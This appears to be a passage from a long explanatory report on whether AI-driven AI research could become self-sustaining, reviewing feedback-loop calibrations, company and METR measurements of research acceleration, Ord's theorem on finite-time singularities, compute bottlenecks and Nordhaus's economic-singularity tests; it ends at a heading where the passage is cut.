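Slow adoption of AI elsewhere wouldn't necessarily slow AI research, so the chance of an intelligence explosion depends mainly on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next one. Researchers have begun to roughly estimate this effect, and their estimates are close enough to the threshold for a self-sustaining feedback loop that a reasonable change in one input can move them across it.

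### A condition with three factors

In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, progress accelerates by itself if the direct effect of past discoveries and the effect that runs through AI capability add up to more than one. To compare this condition with data, they rewrote it as a product:

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research, the ratio r used earlier, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of research effort when growth is steady. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year. Research effort has grown about as fast, since leading companies have increased their staff two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. These similar growth rates imply a return of about 1.

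The other two factors need a scale for capability. Cunningham and colleagues used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organization Epoch AI produces by combining results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score. A combined scale can still measure progress after the best systems have mastered the easier tests, because harder ones replace them. A point on the index has no natural meaning, but for comparison, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7 and 16 more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025.

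Cunningham and colleagues estimate how much capability rises with algorithmic efficiency from the relationship between models' scores and their training compute. Scores are about 4.5 points higher for each doubling of training compute, or 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase, the unit the model uses. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute, so they also use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold increase in efficiency.

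They found almost no direct evidence on how research effort responds to capability, so they worked out how large the response would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. With the other factors at 1 and 6.5, it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a system that scores one point higher must make research about 15 per cent more productive, because a one-point gain requires algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. With a return of 1, keeping up the pace after that takes 15 per cent more research effort, which the improved system has to supply.

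They based a rough estimate of the actual figure on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, studies had not clearly shown any gain. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, well below the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have taken a nearly twelvefold rise over the same 16 points (e^(16/6.5) ≈ 11.7).

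### How far the estimate can be trusted

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because staff were judging their own productivity. The figure also covers only staff's work, which is one part of research. They cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If that share holds for research as a whole, making staff four times as productive would multiply research effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

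The average may also hide a rising trend. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have added about 19 per cent, and the loop would already have crossed the threshold.

The return to research is also uncertain. Published estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending partly on whether they cover only a model's initial training or the whole process of building it. In the table, research effort always grows threefold a year, and only the growth in algorithmic efficiency varies.

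| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | about 800-fold |
| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 19-fold |
| 3-fold (the value they used) | 1.0 | 12-fold |
| 3.5-fold (whole process) | 1.1 | 9-fold |
| 10-fold (whole process) | 2.1 | 3-fold |

In the last row, a fourfold gain is more than enough to sustain the loop. The conclusion that the loop is too weak therefore depends on a number that outside researchers can't measure well, because AI companies have published little about the computing power used for models released since 2024.

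Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold, because the calculation leaves out the computing power that companies use to run AI researchers. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for coding by its own AI systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Including this computing power would lower the return and raise the threshold.

A separate calculation, which doesn't rely on surveys, multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI systems by the benefit of better systems relative to more of them. Older data put this relative benefit between 0.15 and 0.3. Even at 0.3, companies would have to spend more than half of their research budgets on running AI systems to cross the threshold, and at 0.15 no share would be large enough. No data are available on the actual share.

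### A second calibration

Tadepalli asked whether recent trends, if they continued, would eventually let AI progress accelerate with people and chips held fixed, which is a different question from whether the loop has already crossed the threshold. In his model, acceleration requires AI to take over new research tasks fast enough and to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do. Each requirement has its own return, and both returns must exceed one.

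For the first requirement, he used METR's time horizons and assumed that research tasks vary in length the same way METR's tasks do. On that assumption, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work that still needs people, which gives a return of 3.45, well above one. The return for efficiency is only 1.07, meaning that each doubling of total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 that acceleration must exceed.

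Both margins of error extend well below one. Tadepalli drew 200,000 combinations of values from the published ranges, and in 49 per cent of them both returns exceeded one. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. A shortage of computing power for training or experiments would make an explosion less likely, but his model leaves this out.

His more useful result is that the growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together, so it is what researchers most need to find out. None of the 20 per cent of his combinations with the slowest efficiency growth produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest 20 per cent did. The table above is also most sensitive to a measure of efficiency growth, although Tadepalli mainly measures the cost of running AI systems and Cunningham and colleagues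 measure the cost of training them.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic published the most detailed figures in September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It estimated that Claude "led" under 1 per cent of the company's AI research in February and 26 per cent in August, with people still supervising. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the research into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it.

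The rise is striking, but the level is hard to interpret. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published neither the list of tasks nor the individual ratings. Staff spend less time on work that Claude takes over, so the result also depends on which month's hours are used as weights. By the weak-links formula, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, the whole process would be only 1.35 times as fast.

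Anthropic has a separate test for the overall pace of research. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has promised stronger security and monitoring by the time AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. The share of research that Claude led had risen from almost nothing to a quarter, but Anthropic said in its August risk report that it did not believe the pace had doubled.

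OpenAI announced in September, in its post *Research acceleration*, that it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI made the measurements itself, and Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. Such a system could speed up research a good deal, but we can't tell from the definition by how much.

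The newsletter *2027*, by therandomarchivist, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", where RSI means recursive self-improvement. It also reports that in November OpenAI rated a version of its Astra model "High" for self-improvement. Neither statement includes a figure for the strength of the feedback loop.

### What outsiders have found

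The most important outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over 11 weeks, METR examined Anthropic's internal test scores, computing power, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. This assessment is the basis for the doubled pace of improvement mentioned earlier, which began around October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the central estimate of the speedup as a factor of 1.9, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

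Unreleased models matter to this finding. Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump when Mythos appeared, followed by progress at the old rate. With unreleased models included, the trend line stays steeper than before. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had apparently already crossed its own threshold.

However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the size of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Most of the tests have clear answers.

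METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Readers can't check the 80 per cent, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says much of this evidence could be interpreted in several ways. The Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

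Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, argues that doubling the pace of overall progress requires far more than doubling the speed of research work, because AI assistance doesn't itself add chips or data. According to figures collected by Cunningham and colleagues, training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Better algorithms therefore supplied about 42 per cent of the combined growth. If computing power kept growing at its old rate while overall progress became 1.9 times as fast, algorithms must have improved about three times as fast as before.

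Even a large speedup in AI research wouldn't show that the acceleration can sustain itself, because AI companies have kept adding people and chips, and a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still speed up research.

Another METR finding comes closer to the missing factor. According to The Indian Express, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the gain they reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Cunningham and colleagues calculated a threshold at which research effort doubles every 4.5 points. If the newer model is less than 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, these answers put the loop above the threshold. If it is ten points ahead, the gain is only about 7 per cent a point, which is below the threshold. The figures come from informal polls and interviews, and they again describe people's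 work instead of all the inputs to research.

Tests of AI working alone have been less impressive. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. In a September essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam read OpenAI's results on its own research tasks as flat.

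In another test, described by Cunningham and colleagues, METR measured how much agents could speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 per cent. An agent that finds only the easy improvements can raise a company's pace once but not again. Anthropic and OpenAI have since surpassed the models used in these tests, so the results are weak evidence about the systems that METR examined in the autumn.

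### Whether computers would hold back the researchers

A company with millions of AI researchers would still need computers for their experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computers matter equally at first, and a company then gets 100 times as many researchers without any more computers. With an elasticity of 2, research effort rises about 30-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it nearly doubles, but would never fully double no matter how many more researchers the company added.

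Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries. An elasticity above 1 means that companies respond to a 10 per cent change in relative prices by changing their ratio of computing power to staff by more than 10 per cent. Their estimate was 2.58, which means that researchers can largely make up for a shortage of computing power.

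They then repeated the estimate, assuming that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the company's biggest models. Under this assumption, progress depends on how many such experiments a company can run. As models grew, the cost of each experiment rose faster than salaries, yet companies spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

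The data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether experiments have to grow with the models. There are also only 27 yearly observations. Whitfill and Wu did not know how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second version, this means assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that the result could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about nine times as much of OpenAI's computing power in 2024 as final training runs did. The gap between the two figures is very large, though they may be based on different definitions of research.

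If the elasticity is below 1, software alone could cause an explosion only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced. But if ideas did become easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

#### Efficiency that depends on scale

Computing power may also determine how much the discoveries improve efficiency. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for this gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more computing power it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Adding published estimates for improvements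 they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gains in the move from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a 352-fold advantage. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data together made up 88 per cent of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

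If these results hold, AI researchers working with fixed hardware would achieve less than historical trends suggest. They might also overlook the best ideas, since a method that works very well at large scale can look ordinary in a small test. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues would then be too favourable to an explosion, because it treats efficiency and computing power as interchangeable.

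The evidence has gaps. The largest transformer in these experiments had 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, so the 352-fold figure is a very long extrapolation. The study also covers only the period before reasoning models. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large computers because they expected larger computers every year. If computers stopped getting larger, researchers would have reason to look for methods that work well on the ones they had.

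METR saw no sign of a bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this conclusion. The finding is also weak evidence on whether an intelligence explosion could happen on fixed hardware, since Anthropic's computing power was still growing.

### Acceleration that stays narrow

AI could rapidly get better at improving AI without getting much better at other work. Cunningham and colleagues divide capability into a narrow kind, which helps find better algorithms, and a broad kind, which helps produce goods and services. The research loop requires only the narrow kind, so it could become self-sustaining while AI's progress in law, nursing or management continued at its old pace.

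This is plausible because a computer can check many improvements to algorithms automatically, whereas work such as running a hospital gives slower and more ambiguous feedback. Much of mathematics and programming is also easy to check, so a narrow acceleration could still have large effects outside AI companies.

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the stronger claim that automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence. Reed argues that nobody can become good at solving problems without a source of those problems, and that the only source is slow contact with the real world. On this view, AI systems confined to a data centre could keep raising their scores on the tests available there without becoming generally superhuman.

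But some skills do transfer: a language model trained on text can write software for a business it has never encountered. Cunningham and colleagues also mention that a narrow system might discover a way of learning from very few examples, which would let AI learn far more from the same amount of contact with the real world. Reed's argument is a good reason to expect broad progress to lag behind narrow progress, but it doesn't establish how long the lag would be.

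Even the narrow loop might produce only a short burst of progress. If AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, the weak-links formula limits the total saving to half. Some techniques can also yield only limited gains. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

The Epoch index can't reliably distinguish narrow progress from broad progress, because benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to check. A rising score might mean that AI is getting better at most work, or only at the kind of work that benchmarks test.

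### Measurements that would settle the matter

Companies could improve the evidence most quickly by publishing data they already have. If they disclosed the computing power used for each model since 2024, outsiders could estimate how fast efficiency is growing, the number that matters most in Tadepalli's analysis. Like Chan and colleagues, Cunningham and colleagues ask for a breakdown of research spending. Measuring efficiency separately for small and large models would test whether the gains depend on scale.

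Measuring how research effort responds to capability calls for an experiment. A company could randomly give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same computing budget, and compare their progress. If the models were two points apart on the Epoch index, the first group would have to be about 36 per cent more productive to meet the baseline threshold. The trial would provide measurements in place of employees' guesses, though a team's progress over a few weeks may not reliably predict discoveries that take a year.

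Cunningham and colleagues suggest testing whether computing power is a bottleneck by randomly varying both the labour and the computing power that teams receive. Using AI labour would make this experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option would be for companies to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a criterion for recursive self-improvement: each generation has to help build a successor that is better at making improvements, either because it needs less work for a similar gain or because it gains more from the same resources. A laboratory could test the loop over several generations by giving each one the same chips and letting it improve the next without human help. If the improvements kept arriving faster, the loop would be above the threshold for that kind of research.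 Tests on unrelated work would show whether the gains were broad.

Governments are starting to take an interest in such evidence. On 30 November, the UK's AI Security Institute published its *Technical primer* on how companies use AI to build AI, which covers the information that would help governments and the public track this. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. Anthropic could publish growth rates and spending shares without handing over the "roadmap" he fears, because they would help competitors much less than the research methods it wants to protect.

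## Would accelerating growth run away or level off?

If AI research passes the threshold, so that each improvement makes the next arrive sooner, growth would accelerate, but it wouldn't necessarily become infinite in a finite time. Ord argues that recent models of an intelligence explosion don't distinguish these two outcomes because of the equation they use, and that a finite-time singularity is harder to reach than the models suggest.

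The equation is

dA/dt = kA^r

where A is the level of AI and k sets the pace. The exponent r equals 1 + λ − β in the research model, so it differs from the ratio λ/β. When r is 1, growth is exponential. Any r above 1 gives a finite-time singularity. If A starts at 1 and k is 1 a year, an r of 1.2 takes A to infinity after 5 years, and an r of 1.01 does so after 100. The equation has no setting that produces acceleration without a singularity.

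### A test for infinity

Ord replaces kA^r with f(A), which can be any rule that links the level of AI to its rate of improvement. A small gain dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and adding up these times gives the date of the singularity:

time to infinity = ∫ dA / f(A), from the starting level to infinity

The curve has a singularity at that date if the integral is finite and f(A) stays positive, but it never reaches one if the integral is infinite.

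The same test works with doublings. When f(A) is A^1.2, each doubling takes 13 per cent less time than the last, so the times for infinitely many doublings add up to a finite total. When f(A) is A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which also rises for ever. Starting from A = 2, the first doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years. But the nth doubling takes roughly 1/n years, and 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … has no finite total. A grows doubly exponentially, as A = 2^(e^t).

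| Years | f(A) = A | f(A) = A log A | f(A) = A^1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 15 | 168 | 43 |
| 3 | 40 | 1.1 million | 690 |
| 4 | 109 | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 570,000 |
| 5 | 297 | 5 × 10⁴⁴ | no finite value |

The curve in the last column becomes infinite after 4.35 years. The doubly exponential curve has no singularity, but it is higher than the other curve from early in the second year until about an hour before the other becomes infinite.

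Growth of this kind could occur if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, perhaps because they learn a little from one another. Kurzweil favoured the same equation in 2003. Ord admits that few formulas fall between exponential growth and a singularity, and that duplicated work or harder problems could easily rule them out. He says this case alone would have been only a footnote.

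### The length of the loop

His stronger argument is that each round of improvement takes time. The equations above assume that every tiny gain immediately helps to produce the next. In practice, researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a system and put that system to work before it can contribute to the next one. Feedback between a microphone and its loudspeaker has a similar delay. If they are 30 metres apart, the noise grows in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound has to travel that distance each time.

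If each loop takes the same amount of time, the level of AI can never reach infinity, however large the gains, because each loop adds a finite amount and only a finite number of loops fit before any given date. Suppose each loop takes six months and squares the level of AI, starting from 10. The level goes to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. After five years and ten loops, it is a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros, which is still finite.

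The loops therefore have to get shorter fast enough for their total time to stay finite. If they take 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year and so on, a thousand loops take 7.5 years, a million take 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the first takes a year and each later loop takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's sum, infinitely many loops take two years in total.

Ord turns this into a theorem. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth loop and ΔAₙ the gain it brings. The curve has a singularity if, and only if, both of these hold:

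- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite time.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows without limit.

If each loop isn't enough shorter than the last, growth can't become infinite in a finite time, however large the gain per loop. Ord gives the example of a process whose nth loop takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after 25 months it has 620 digits, but it never becomes infinite. A second process, whose nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, does reach infinity after about 101 years, although A has risen only from 1 to about 3 at 25 months.

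The theorem is correct, but it has little to do with urgency. In the example, people would be far more alarmed living through the process without a singularity than the one with it.

The length of the loop, or generation time, is worth measuring directly, because a shrinking doubling time isn't evidence that the loop is getting shorter. In the squaring example, the doubling time falls towards zero while the loop stays at six months. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's initial training and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

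### Four phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that companies could shorten the whole loop to almost nothing. An AI system can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. But better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. He expects the quick loops to stop producing gains soon if the model inside them stays the same. This is a reasonable judgement, but not a measurement.

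If the loop has a minimum length, he finds the following sequence plausible:

0. AI improves exponentially at the pace of human researchers.
1. AI takes over more of the research and the loop gets shorter, so the growth rate rises.
2. The loop reaches its minimum length, and growth is exponential again but much faster.
3. AI approaches a ceiling, and progress levels off.

An invented example shows how the phases fit together. Each loop makes AI 50 per cent better. The first loop takes a year, and each later one takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one month. The ceiling is a million times the starting level.

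If the loops had no minimum length, they would all fit into five years and AI would become infinitely good. Because they have one, they stop getting shorter after about 4.7 years. At the end of year five, AI is about 660 times better than at the start and is improving 130-fold a year. A year later it reaches a tenth of its ceiling, and then it begins to slow noticeably.

The theorem doesn't imply this sequence, because the second exponential phase depends on every loop producing the same percentage gain. If later loops produced larger percentage gains, growth would keep accelerating even after loops reached their minimum length, as it does in the squaring example. If each loop added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear. Ord allows for other patterns, and nobody has data on gains per loop in fully automated research.

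Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, found a related speed limit with a different model. He uses a reproduction number like the one for an epidemic, which is above one when an improvement in AI leads to enough further improvement to outweigh the rising difficulty of research. If the number is 2 and an improvement takes six months to lead to better research, the effect of an extra improvement can double every six months at most. More staff and chips bring the process closer to that limit but can't take it past it.

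### What the modellers say about training time

The researchers whose models Ord criticizes don't appear to have published a reply. They may not disagree with much of his paper. Forethought, which publishes several of those models, also published his paper, and Ord thanks Davidson in it for discussions.

Forethought had also considered the length of the loop more than a year earlier. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts from the fact that a leading model takes about three months to train. Suppose software efficiency has to double five times before research goes twice as fast. The whole loop goes twice as fast only if training also takes half as long. A company can achieve this with a sixth doubling, which lets it train an equally good model with half the computing power. Progress still accelerates, but its pace doubles after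 every six doublings in efficiency instead of every five.

In this analysis, the time each loop takes keeps shrinking fast enough to meet the condition in Ord's theorem. The disagreement is therefore about how long a company could keep shortening its training runs. Forethought assumes that the training work can be divided among enough chips, and concedes that retraining could slow progress much more if the work can't be divided that way.

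Training time matters more if automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. In one of Forethought's simulations, software efficiency initially doubles about once a month. Efficiency becomes infinite after 5 months if improvements take effect immediately, after 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and after 16 months if it lasts 100 days. Improvements that don't require retraining could shorten the delay.

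The delay could matter long before any singularity. In the earlier calculation, based on estimates cited by Chan and colleagues, efficiency is doubling every two weeks by the time progress is ten times as fast. If each improvement had to wait for a three-month training run, each new model would have to be about 100 times as efficient as the last to keep up that pace. The delay is therefore a good reason to doubt the fastest timetables, but a much weaker reason to doubt that progress would accelerate at all.

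### Where the ceiling might be

Ord lists several limits at which AI could level off:

- **Physics.** Matter and energy limit how much computing anyone can do. The solar system has only one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Chips.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be much less intelligent than some other design running on the same hardware.
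- **Data.** AI may be unable to learn some skills because nobody has recorded how to do them.

Intelligence may also have limits. A perfect reasoner would still have to do experiments, and it could still lose an unfair game. Progress might stop before reaching those limits, either because of flaws in the AI that began the process or because the systems became too complex to improve. Two intelligence explosions could therefore end at very different levels. People who imagine the result as an all-knowing machine are assuming that nothing would stop progress earlier.

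Forethought expects the data limit to slow AI progress without preventing acceleration. Companies currently improve their training data by drawing on human experts and on software that people have written. Once AI is better than the experts, it will have to create better examples than any that exist. It will also have to master new techniques without the millions of tutorials and discussions from which it learned the current ones. If these problems made every step take 50 per cent longer, for example, each step could still be shorter than the last, and the total time would increase by only 50 per cent.

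That reasoning holds only if the handicap stays about the same. If steps would otherwise shrink by 13 per cent each time, a handicap that grew by 15 per cent a step would cancel the acceleration. Forethought argues that the handicap wouldn't grow, because each new technique arrives with equally little written about it, but there is no evidence yet from AI that has gone far beyond its human sources.

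Forethought gives more weight to the limit on computing power. Because some algorithms depend on scale, it suggests that algorithmic progress might be only half as fast if the computing power used for training stopped growing. That would halve the ratio λ/β. The central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite would then fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, all below the threshold for acceleration.

A ceiling may also be temporary. In Burtsev's model, research gets harder as AI nears the limit of the current approach, until the reproduction number falls below one and the acceleration ends. A new design could raise the limit and start another burst, so long-term progress might consist of several explosions separated by slower periods.

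#### Infinities that do no harm

A measure such as METR's time horizon can reach infinity when the underlying ability merely becomes perfect. Ord compares such cases to one in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained a singularity at the hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that it came only from the coordinates he had used, unlike the singularity at the centre, which no change of coordinates removes.

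An infinite time horizon would resemble the singularity at the edge of a black hole, which is an artifact of the coordinates used to describe it. It also wouldn't imply a faster research loop, because the time horizon measures the length of tasks AI can complete, not how fast it works. Even infinite efficiency might not help AI much with work that no program can grade.

### Levelling off above human ability

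Rising growth rates don't show that a singularity is coming. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in the first month, 20 per cent in the second and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, the measure would rise about 310-fold in the first year, but it would still be finite at every date.

Data could not settle the matter, because the integral depends on how f(A) behaves at levels of AI that nobody has observed. Returns that are weak now could become strong later, or the reverse. Ord therefore treats an elasticity above one as limited evidence that growth is heading for infinity. It is better evidence about whether progress is accelerating now, which is usually what governments need to know.

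A process that levels off can still pass a tipping point. Every epidemic eventually slows as it runs out of people to infect, but by then it may have infected most of a country. Burtsev's scenarios show how this could happen with AI. They all have the same ceiling and differ only in the strength of the feedback. The times are in years from 2026.

| Feedback | Human-level AI | Superintelligence | Gap |
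|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 96 | 72 years |
| Below the threshold throughout | 21 | 74 | 53 years |
| Slightly above it for a time | 13 | 25 | 12 years |
| Strong | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 years |
| Very strong | 4.5 | 4.95 | 5 months |

Burtsev chose these strengths for illustration and says the dates are not forecasts. He also placed superintelligence at 80 per cent of the way to the ceiling, so the model can't show whether AI would get that far. It does show that the transition can be abrupt even with a ceiling. With very strong feedback, AI goes from human level to superintelligence in five months and then levels off.

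The table assumes that power stations and data centres keep up with the software. In a separate exercise, Burtsev supposes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much computing power as human-level AI, and that the supply grows by about 28 per cent a year. Even if companies started with eight times the computing power needed for human-level AI, they would take another ten years to reach 100 times. A five-month transition would then be impossible unless better algorithms greatly reduced the requirement.

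Ord thinks recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, according to a summary of his July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, which emphasizes the "probably". He doesn't conclude that self-improvement would be safe. Even a constant tenfold speed-up would leave people a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

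## Has software begun to command real-world resources at the scale of an economy?

Even a strong research loop needs chips, electricity and money from the wider economy. National accounts and company results record this spending, so economists can look there for the economic tipping point. By late 2026 these sources showed enormous spending on AI but little sign of software choosing and paying for purchases without people.

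### Nordhaus's tests

In 2015 the Yale economist William Nordhaus proposed tests for whether computing was about to transform economic growth. He revised them in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017) and again concluded that the singularity "is not near".

He began by noting that cheap computing doesn't by itself make an economy grow fast. The cost of a standard calculation fell by 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, while productivity growth peaked in the 1950s. Consumers may love their phones, he wrote, but "they cannot eat the electronic output". Production also takes labour, energy and materials, so the effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how easily information capital, such as computers and software, can replace them. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which also determines whether a shortage of computers would hold back AI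 researchers.

The table shows an invented economy with a fixed number of workers, in which capital initially receives a third of income. Effective capital rises when there are more machines or better ones. The first three rows show the factor by which output grows.

| Rise in effective capital | Elasticity 0.8 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| 1,000-fold | 3.6 | 10 | 31 |
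| Million-fold | 4.8 | 100 | 7,500 |
| Capital's final share of income | 2% | 33% | 89% |

If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.8, a shortage of labour keeps output from ever rising much above five times its starting level, whereas at 1.25 output has no ceiling. The three cases are hard to tell apart after a tenfold rise in capital, which is about as far as a forecaster's data might extend.

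Nordhaus simulated an economy with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant workforce and machines that become 10 per cent more productive each year. Growth "goes off the charts" after about 70 years. By year 80, wages grow by 200 per cent a year, even though workers' share of income falls towards zero. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* points out that growth accelerates in this model although the rate of innovation never changes. No machine does research, so the economy passes a tipping point without an intelligence explosion. As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, output stays finite at every date.

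He also considered whether consumers could accelerate growth by spending a growing share of their money on goods that improve quickly. At most, this would raise the economy's growth rate to that of its fastest sector. In US data since 1929, the goods whose prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending, which slowed growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

The more important tests concern production.

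| Sign of an approaching singularity | Evidence up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Recent estimates from 0.7 to 1.25 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | 1.0% a year in 2000–14, well below the 1950s peak | Failed |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000 | Passed |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | Ratio fell 0.2% a year in 2000–12 | Failed |
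| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Intellectual property up from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Passed |
| Unmeasured gains from computing show up in other industries | No general acceleration | Failed |

The first test is the most important but the least informative, because Nordhaus's estimates for 1948 to 2014 ranged from 0.66 to 1.12, depending on his statistical assumptions. Better machines can raise output only a few times over at the low end of that range, but indefinitely at the high end.

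For the two tests that passed, he estimated when the trends would reach the levels at which growth exceeds 20 per cent a year in his simulation. Capital's share of income would reach 80 per cent around 2100, give or take 20 years, though his summary table lists about 100 years, which would be nearer 2117. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

These dates come from extending past trends, so they are open to the same objection as forecasts of rapid growth. The elasticity could also change, since Nordhaus saw no reason why it should stay constant. An AI able to do work that now requires people would presumably raise it, but data from before such an AI existed couldn't show that increase. One contributor to *Are we approaching the singularity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted the tests as evidence against an early singularity but still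 gave one a meaningful probability. That seems fair, because the tests are good evidence that no transformation was under way by 2015 but weaker evidence about what more capable machines would do.

### The same tests in 2026

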